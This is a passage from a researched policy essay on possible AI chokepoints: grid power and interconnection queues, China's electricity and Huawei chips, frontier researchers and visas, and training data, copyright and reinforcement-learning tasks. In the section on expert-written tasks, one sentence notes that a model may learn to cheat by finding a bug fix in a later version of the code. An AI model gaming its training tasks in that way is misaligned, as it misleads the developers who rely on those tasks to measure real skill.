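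The developer also has to ask a utility for a connection. Engineers study whether nearby lines and substations can carry the new load without destabilizing the grid, and the parties settle who pays for upgrades. The wait in the United States averages one to three years, but it can reach seven in Northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers. It can also reach seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

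Speculative requests lengthen these queues. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had data center requests for 293 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). That is almost nine times the most its system has ever carried. Developers often ask for power at several sites and build at one, so the queue greatly overstates future demand. Texas is now sorting the requests. Oncor put forward 45 gigawatts, of which 10 were already in use, and the state's grid operator accepted them on condition that a December audit confirms what the developers said.

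A region with too little generation needs new power plants, which must wait in their own queue to connect to the grid. About 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage are waiting to connect to American grids, but developers built only 13 percent of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020. In 2024 the median project waited 30 months for approval and took another 35 to start operating. Many developers want gas plants because they can run at any hour, but large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive. GE Vernova, a major turbine manufacturer, has sold its output through 2028.

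Power from a distant plant also needs a transmission line, which can take four to eight years to build, according to Akimitsu. The United States built an average of 700 miles of new lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016. A line also needs transformers at each end to change the voltage. Manufacturers make the large ones to order, and the average wait in North America has grown from one year before the pandemic to more than two, partly because many critical parts come from China.

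These waits overlap, so the longest usually determines the opening date. A site beside a strong substation may need little more than a transformer, while a remote one may need a new line and a new power plant.

Regulators are trying to shorten the process. Five regional grid operators sent reform plans to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia, proposed studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). But there will be no uniform national shortcut. At the end of the month, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) found that developers face a more fractured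 set of rules than ever.

### Ways around the grid

Many developers now generate power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, mostly by burning gas. The Colossus facility in Tennessee uses roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which relies partly on turbines, had its first 147 megawatts running in thirteen months. On-site generation can let a data center open a year or more earlier, but it costs more than grid power in most places and pollutes the air nearby. It also requires spare generators or batteries in case a turbine fails. Supplying several gigawatts this way would be harder. Most operators plan to switch to the grid when they can.

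In Texas, Google's subsidiary Intersect builds solar farms and batteries alongside data centers. Other companies are converting cryptocurrency mines, which already have large grid connections and cooling systems.

A cheaper option is to use the existing grid at the right times. Utilities size a grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data center that switches to batteries or slows its work during those hours can connect without a new power plant. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University study that concluded the American system can already power very large additions of data centers. FERC has approved such interruptible service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region in the central states (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*). *Power system plans to meet large-load demand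 miss near-term solutions* (Trabish, 2026) reports that regional planners elsewhere are also working on flexible access to existing lines, though some analysts want them to do more to raise the lines' capacity.

Interruptions cost a data center little. A site that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6 percent of its operating time. Under the Carnegie model's ratio of revenue to value, this loss would reduce the site's value by about 1 percent, while waiting an extra year would reduce it by 5.5 percent.

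These workarounds help explain why American construction has continued despite the queues. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds by the end of 2026, compared with a little over 24 in China. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI hardware, argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The national total supports their view so far, although power can still be a bottleneck for a company with chips in storage.

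### China's spare power

If electricity decided who led in AI, China would have the best prospects. It generated about a third as much power as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the difference as an "electron gap" that could help China catch up.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centers running American hardware, more than double the figure for the United States. This counts firm supply that would be left after other demand has grown, at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour. In the near term, much of it would come from coal plants, most of which now run well under half the time. The estimate measures available electricity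 and does not predict how many data centers China will build.

But China can't fill those data centers with American hardware, and its own chips use more power for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has only a third of the performance of a Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, but Huawei uses enough of them to make its system about 1.7 times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei's system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. It therefore draws 3.9 times the power and uses about 2.3 times as much energy per calculation.

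Goujon and colleagues use a ratio of 2.5, which cuts the Chinese figure from 280 gigawatts to about 110. They consider this enough to match total American computing capacity in 2030. The calculation assumes that the ratio stays about the same through 2030, but it will rise if Chinese chipmakers remain stuck on older manufacturing processes while Nvidia moves to better ones. Even a ratio of 4 would leave China with 70 gigawatts. Goujon and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is making enough advanced chips to use the power.

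### Horinger as a test

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what abundant energy achieves when chips are scarce. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for Epoch AI using satellite images. They counted and measured each building's cooling units, because a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers use. They identified which buildings were running partly by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and blurred colors around moving fans. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

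Three buildings at Horinger were running by August 2026, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if the top of that range were correct. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center had reached Horinger's present capacity by August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since.

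Horinger has less computing power than Colossus 2 partly because its chips are less efficient and partly because Huawei has installed much less hardware. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about 2.1 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100. Nvidia's Blackwell system needs about 0.8 kilowatts for the same computing power. If Horinger used that 170 megawatts to run Blackwell systems, it would have the equivalent of about 210,000 H100s, still less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power.

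One site is not enough to show that chips are the constraint, because Huawei could have spread its chips among many data centers. Cottier and Bye searched for larger ones in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. National figures also suggest that chips are the constraint. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia. At Horinger's rate of power use, all the 910B and 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would draw a little over 2 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the 280 gigawatts that Rhodium expects China to have available.

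Horinger is weaker evidence about speed, because a well-managed American project can match its pace. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running about 20 months later, by June 2025.

### Who could withhold electricity

Electricity can be the binding constraint in the United States and much of Europe, but not in China. No one controls the world's supply, and a country that needs more can add whichever kind of plant it can build fastest. Electricity is highly controllable within a utility's own territory, where the utility can meter a data center precisely and disconnect it within minutes. But neither the United States nor China can shut off the other's power plants. To deny a rival electricity for AI, a state would have to withhold equipment such as turbines and transformers, or withhold the chips.

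Supporters of the electricity view can reply that a government gains from controlling its own land even if it doesn't control the world's electricity supply, because it issues the permits and so decides who builds there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host can tax data centers, inspect them and make foreign companies work with local partners. They compare a group of host countries to the oil exporters in OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could hurt others if its holder could credibly take it offline.

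That comparison overstates the power of small hosts. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the formula for import prices given earlier implies that withdrawing 9 percent of supply raises the price by about 10 percent. Customers would notice, but they could buy computing elsewhere. The United States has a far larger share, with almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. If it closed them to foreign users, many would have no alternative at first, although China, its main rival, has its own land and electricity.

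Most hosts also depend on someone else for hardware. The UAE can tell its state-owned utilities to put a data center first, and American developers value that speed highly, but it still needs chips that Washington can refuse to license. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves note that a host does not automatically control the models trained on its soil. A government can use permits to bargain over the terms for building and to keep out companies it distrusts, but it cannot use them to stop a rival country from building on its own territory. A country that is slow to issue permits mainly holds back its own developers.

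Electricity costs little relative to a data center's revenue, which weakens the power of anyone who tries to withhold it. In the Carnegie model, electricity costs less than 5 percent of an American AI data center's annual revenue, and generally less than 10 percent even under less favorable assumptions. New Street Research, an investment firm, estimates that the chips and servers lose about seven times the electricity bill in value each year. A developer can therefore afford to pay twice the normal price for power, run its own turbines or move to another country if that gets its chips working sooner. A rich buyer of electricity can usually find another source, unlike a buyer of gallium.

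For the same reason, cheap power gives China only a small cost advantage. China benefits more from having so much power ready to use, but how much more depends on the chips it can get. Rhodium estimates that replacing Chinese accelerators with American ones would raise the computing that China's spare electricity could support in 2030 from 110 to 280 gigawatts' worth. American developers would gain much less from an equal shipment of chips if they had to store them while waiting for a grid connection.

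## The view that researchers are the chokepoint

A company can have chips and power and still produce a mediocre model. Meta was already one of Nvidia's largest customers when it released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. It responded by hiring researchers for unprecedented pay. People who see talent as the chokepoint conclude that few people know how to train a frontier model, and that whoever employs them has an advantage rivals can't buy from a manufacturer.

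Author lists give a rough sense of how few people develop frontier models. OpenAI credited 265 people on the system card for o1, its 2024 reasoning model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, credited 197 on the paper for its V3 model, including 148 in research and engineering. Its paper on R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets in January 2025, listed only 18 core contributors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on a composite index of benchmarks by July 2026. If each employed 300 such contributors, the total would be about 1,800. The real number is probably higher, since author lists are incomplete and laboratories have grown, but it is still small for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

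Much of what these researchers know isn't written down. A paper usually describes the method that worked, but seldom the many that failed or how the engineers noticed that a training run on thousands of chips was going wrong. People mostly learn these things by working on a large run with someone who has done it before.

### What Meta's money bought

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Andrew Bosworth, a Meta executive, told employees that the figure was total pay and applied only to some hires, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), citing WIRED, put the top packages at up to $300 million over four years. Ruoming Pang left Apple for a package worth $200 million over several years (Fortune, 2025). Meta also invested $14.3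 billion in Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to bring in its founder, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. Rivals responded by hiring from Meta and from each other (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*).

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and ranked behind only three others, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The firm's index scores are comparable only within a version. On the version it used that summer, Muse Spark scored 43, its July successor 51 and its August successor 54, while the leading model scored 61 (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026)). In October, Muse Wonder Full came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). In November, Meta's small model Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial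 Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

Meta went from an embarrassing release to the edge of the frontier in about a year and a half, but it also bought compute during that time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that the company had committed "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before seeing the models. Fifty researchers on the highest reported package would cost much less, at $15 billion over four years. Llama 4 suggests that compute was not enough without the right people, but we can't tell from Meta's recovery what the same people would have done without the compute.

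Researchers were arguably Meta's binding constraint in 2025, but they were not a chokepoint, because Meta had the money to hire them and did, and OpenAI could only make counteroffers. Meta can't be sure of keeping them either. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers in the industry, came to Meta from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and was leaving by September 2026, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, a co-founder of that start-up (MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026)).

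### Where researchers train and where they work

For a state, the researchers' location matters most. The think tank MacroPolo used to track this through papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among researchers in its top tier, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, and the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. These figures are old, and they always described academic research better than frontier laboratories, which publish little.

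Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, examined the 223 people credited on the five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025. They used OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, to reconstruct where each person had studied or worked. Of the 201 people whose affiliations they found, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year, and only 15 still had one in 2025. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that added DeepSeek's next two papers.

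| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Credited authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

China can evidently train frontier researchers at home. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's typical author also had a publication record similar to that of the typical author on OpenAI's o1 team, with a slightly higher h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) and somewhat fewer citations.

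The individual records are less reliable than they look in the table. OpenAlex assembles its profiles with software, and many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. The 2025 data places DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company, so some profiles probably mix up namesakes. Such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true share of purely Chinese careers could be higher. It could also be lower, because OpenAlex misses study abroad by people who published nothing there. The most experienced people have more foreign ties than the rest. Only 10 of the 31 who worked on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers, compared with more than half of all authors.

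Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. Their sample can't establish this because it consists of people who work for a company in Hangzhou, so it would include few who stayed in the United States. When the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, it found 87 of them still there in 2025. American laboratories depend on such researchers. According to The New York Times, all eleven researchers whom Meta named to its new laboratory in mid-2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China.

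### Visas, contracts and travel bans

Immigration law is the United States' main tool for controlling where researchers work. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with many new petitions for the H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. A frontier laboratory would hardly notice the fee, which is about 0.03 percent of a $300 million pay package. But for a university hiring a young researcher, it might exceed the first year's salary. The fee is therefore hardest on universities, where future frontier researchers train.

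Refusing a Chinese researcher a visa is also likely to leave them working in China, whereas refusing Nvidia an export license keeps its chips out of the country. Washington can keep foreigners out of American laboratories, and perhaps from learning what is known there, but it can't stop China from employing its own graduates.

Employers have tried to keep researchers with non-compete agreements, which bar someone from joining a rival for a set period. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, enforces almost none of them. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some departing staff in London idle for up to a year. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. A year away from such a fast-moving field makes a researcher less useful to a competitor,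 but the researcher can still join afterwards.

Trade-secret law applies everywhere in the United States, and the penalties can be severe. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he copied thousands of pages about the company's AI hardware and software. The law works best against people who take files. A court can order an engineer not to use a particular secret, but it can't make them forget years of experience. Methods leak through that experience when staff move.

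China can go further because it can stop its citizens from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. An exit ban comes closest to treating a researcher like a machine under export controls. It could prevent a rival from hiring someone who is already in China, but it can't make that person do good research. Its only effect on researchers who have already left is to give them a good reason not to return.

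To attract researchers from abroad, China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025. DeepSeek has relied less on foreign recruitment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that he hired young researchers from Chinese universities while competitors spent heavily on returnees (ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). He keeps them partly through working conditions. Staff rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Even so, several core authors left in 2025 and early 2026, including one whom the internet company Tencent hired away (LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*).

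### Does talent follow compute?

Liang himself thinks the chokepoint is compute rather than researchers. According to Goujon and colleagues, he told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps with the United States in talent, models and applications all come from a gap in computing resources. He said that a laboratory with little compute runs fewer experiments, so its staff have fewer chances to become good researchers, and that ambitious researchers prefer to work where a shortage of chips won't hold up their ideas. If he is right, an embargo on chips will also restrict China's supply of talent after a few years.

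The remarks come from leaked minutes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed as authentic when Zhang described them in July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. But people who spoke to Bloomberg said DeepSeek then paused a new fundraising round, partly because the online reports frustrated Liang (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that the leak was at least close to the truth. Even so, Liang was speaking to people whose money would pay for more chips, so he had a motive to present compute as the problem.

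The first half of his argument is persuasive. According to the minutes, the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time and the best Chinese ones use tens of billions. Engineers who have never trained a model at the larger scale can't know what goes wrong there. DeepSeek's stock of chips, equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series, had mostly arrived in the previous two months.

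The second half fits the evidence less well. Meta had plenty of compute in early 2025 but still had to pay huge sums to attract people, and Tulloch later left one of the best-equipped labs in the world. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, resigned from Google in August 2026, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek kept most of its people with far less hardware. Good researchers also attract the money that buys compute. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion from investors after its researchers made it famous.

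DeepSeek's own estimate of its position suggests that skill can make up for a good deal of missing compute. According to the minutes, it is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and has about a twentieth of their computing power. If training compute doubles every six months, a company with a twentieth of the leaders' compute would be about 26 months behind. DeepSeek's estimated lag is 8 to 14 months shorter than that, which is a crude measure of what it gained from its people and methods. Some of that gain may come from methods or model outputs borrowed from others.

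Liang's other answers complicate his claim too. In an unofficial translation published by The Low Down, he says that the most exploratory research mainly needs ideas and very few chips. He also says that China's shortage of high-quality training data will mostly take time to fix, and that neither money nor chips would speed this up. He expects any talent shortage to pass within two or three years because "training people is fast". If he is right about talent, researchers would be a weak chokepoint, whether or not he is right about compute. His forecast may hold better for competent engineers than for the few dozen people who lead the largest training runs.

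### Leaving as leverage

Researchers can also withhold their work, and some did in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

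The resignations drew much public attention, but any effect on the pace of development is hard to find. Meta released Muse Wonder four days after Bengio's appeal. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that this ended any hope of slowing the frontier by agreement, since coordination fails if one party refuses and Zuckerberg wants to go faster. Anthropic released its next flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9. A company with hundreds of researchers can lose several and carry on, and it may replace them with people who worry less. Those who leave also lose their say in the laboratory's work. Supporters of leaving can reply that a few months is too short a test, and that a company known for driving away careful people may find it harder to recruit.

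Pressure from staff who stay may have more effect than resignations. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither company attributed this to the resignations.

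Employees have changed a company's course when enough of them acted together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little, and they wanted to keep building the same technology. Employees who walked out to slow AI would have to give up the work and the pay, and the walkout would have to spread to several laboratories in at least two countries. It would also have to happen before AI systems do enough of the research for a company to manage without the people who left.

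## The view that data is the chokepoint

Rival laboratories buy chips from the same makers, hire each other's researchers and read the same papers. People who see data as the chokepoint expect it to be the lasting difference between laboratories, because a company with records that nobody else has can teach its model things that competitors can't. Huxiu's *Grok 4.5发布后遭安全质疑* (2026), a Chinese news article, calls data the moat of large models. It credits the progress of Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceX, to tens of thousands of Nvidia chips and a large amount of code data from Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool. A month later SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

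Training data ranges from old newspapers to simulated spreadsheets, and some kinds are much scarcer or easier to withhold than others. An older form of the argument, that the public web is finite and developers will soon have used it all, covers only part of this data.

| Kind of data | Is it scarce? | Can a holder keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Good text is | Hardly, since anyone can collect it |
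| Books, news and other archives | Somewhat | In law, though copies circulate |
| Records of people working with AI | Yes | Yes, but each company has only its own users' |
| Records held by states and industries | Depends on the field | Yes, while they stay private |
| Expert-made tasks and simulated environments | Good ones are | For a time, by exclusive contract |
| Machine-generated data | Not for a developer with enough compute | No |

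States and industries have the firmest legal control over data. A health service can refuse to share patient records, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 restricts exports of data that the government classes as important. Companies can also shut AI systems out of their products. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool and blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain's Epoch AI study of the market for training tasks. Other companies cooperate with AI developers. Benchling, for example, works with Anthropic on software for biologists. A single refusal makes a model less capable in one field or on one website. There is little public evidence that any state's or industry's private records are necessary for a frontier model.

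### The forecast that public text would run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known forecast that AI developers will run out of text, in *Will we run out of data?* They measured text in tokens, the fragments that language models read, each about 0.8 of an English word. To estimate the stock, they multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. Their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of that was good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text several times, which raised the effective stock to about 400 trillion.

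The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Private messages and closed social networks would postpone this by only about a year and a half, and no single company holds them all. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop, because they thought developers would probably find other sources in time. But Musk claimed in early 2025 that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted," and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the world had reached "peak data," according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*.

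At the forecast growth rate, the largest training sets would have reached 58 to 86 trillion tokens by 2026. Developers who publish the size of their training sets use far less. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, about 5 percent of the estimated effective stock. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from South Korea, gives 8.2 trillion. The leading American laboratories keep their figures secret, so outsiders can check the forecast only against more open developers.

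Those developers still have unused public text, but they have changed what they train on. Models generated about 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens and more than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion in the mix that Arcee drew from. This is probably because much of the unused web text is of poor quality, and model-generated text can be better.

### Making data with compute

Most of Arcee's machine-made text consists of rewrites. A model reads a web page and turns it into something easier to learn from, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out how much of this is worth doing. They count the total cost in arithmetic operations as

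cost = 6ND + 4MRD

where N is the number of parameters in the new model, M the number in the model that does the rewriting, D the number of training tokens and R the share of them that are rewrites. If the two models are the same size and 32 percent of the tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds 21 percent to the cost of training.

The researchers trained many small models on different data mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for a larger model. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent at the smallest amount of training compute to 32 percent at 10²² operations. A model trained at that scale with 32 percent rewrites did better than three others with different shares. It also predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with a tenth as much training.

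The rewriter was still slightly better on average and had been trained on better math and code data, so some of the benefit may have come from that data, passed on through the rewrites. A second experiment removed that advantage by using a rewriter that was the same size as the new model and trained on only the same 5 billion tokens of text. Models trained on a mix of original text and rewrites still beat those trained on the original text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters.

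Compute can also get more out of a text without rewriting it. A model that sees the same pages too often starts to memorize them and gets worse at predicting new ones. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) countered this by penalizing large weights much more strongly and by training several models and averaging their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, these methods would match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. If pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and the need for data grows with its square root, that saving would offset about 2.4 years of growth in that need. The experiment used only 200 million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the K2-Horizon corpus, though the researchers project that the saving would last at larger scales. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues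 (2026) cite an argument that most algorithmic progress also works by getting more out of the same data.

A developer can therefore replace a good deal of ordinary text with chip time. This weakens anyone who hopes to gain power by withholding text and makes a chip shortage more damaging.

### What copyright costs

Publishers and authors can't stop companies from copying the web, but they can sue. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Some authors consider this small compensation for the threat they face from AI companies, according to Veltman's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*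 (2026).

The settlement was for pirating books, not for training on them. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring them from pirate sites was not. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A smaller developer could not pay $1.5 billion, but under that ruling it can build a library for the price of the books.

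Licenses cost less than the settlement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles in AI products. In 2024, the Journal valued a five-year agreement between OpenAI and News Corp, the Journal's parent company, at more than $250 million. Both sums are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

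Publishers can choose their customers, too. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon while it was suing OpenAI. But OpenAI could buy news from other publishers, and a model can learn about the world without any one newspaper. So far, the main effect of copyright has been to make AI companies pay for some of their data.

That could change, because judges disagree. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in a similar case in June 2025, wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. If higher courts agreed, every American developer would need licenses, which the richest could most easily afford. Copyright would then protect large American companies from smaller competitors. It would restrain Chinese developers much less, because they train their models beyond the reach of American courts.

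### Tasks that experts write

Many reinforcement learning tasks need a simulated environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must produce a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use such tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

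Cheap tasks can waste money spent on compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, cost $480. Over five training runs, the compute costs $2,400, often more than the task itself. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the cost of compute does explain why laboratories pay for quality. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. It may also learn to cheat, for example by finding the fix for a software bug in a later version of the same code. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

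Tasks and compute are therefore complements, and a laboratory with plenty of chips but poor tasks wastes much of its money. But the supply of tasks is spread across many producers. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and laboratories also build their own. A buyer can pay four to five times the usual price for exclusive use. At a usual price of $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy exclusive use of about 110,000 tasks, and a competitor could still hire other experts to write similar ones.

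Machines can write some training tasks. *OpenSeeker* (2026) describes how an academic team used only 11,700 machine-made examples to build a search agent that rivaled those of large companies. The team then published the examples. Machine-made tasks work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Defenders of the data view reply that in a new field somebody first has to judge what a good answer is. The K2-Horizon results give them some support. Its largest model did well at programming and office work, but its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning, despite the trillions of machine-made tokens in its training. But a larger model might have done better with the same data. Even if expert judgment can't be synthesized, universities and companies in many countries employ people who have it, so although it is expensive, it would be hard for anyone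 to monopolize.

### Records of people at work

Records of people using a model in their work are the best remaining candidate for a chokepoint. A developer can learn where its model fails from the corrections users make, the suggestions they reject and the tasks they abandon. A company with more users gets more of these records, can build a better model from them and may then attract still more users. A newcomer with the same chips still couldn't buy several years of these records.

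Cursor has published some of the clearest evidence for this view. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into scores. The company collects billions of tokens of use, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it, all in about five hours. They argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, so the model learns things from real users that it would miss in artificial environments. In one comparison, the updated model's edits were 2.3 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 percent. Cursor used a similar method on its tool for suggesting the next edit, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. According to ZenML, the tool made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them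 at a 28 percent higher rate.

These gains are useful, but they are the company's own claims about its product, and they don't show that a rival without the records would fall steadily behind. Cursor also relied on outside work. It built Composer 2.5 on the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, and the result ranked third on an index of programming agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's users may have contributed a lot to that result, but additional code and simulated tasks also contributed.

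SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is equally hard to interpret. Lee (2026), in *SpaceX acquires Cursor to bolster xAI and court AI developers*, sees it as a way to get business customers, a developer community and valuable code data. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said the benefit was access to SpaceX's chips and didn't mention data. Musk's AI company already had a constant supply of posts from the social network X. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, observed that these posts and a huge stock of chips had not been enough to produce a frontier model.

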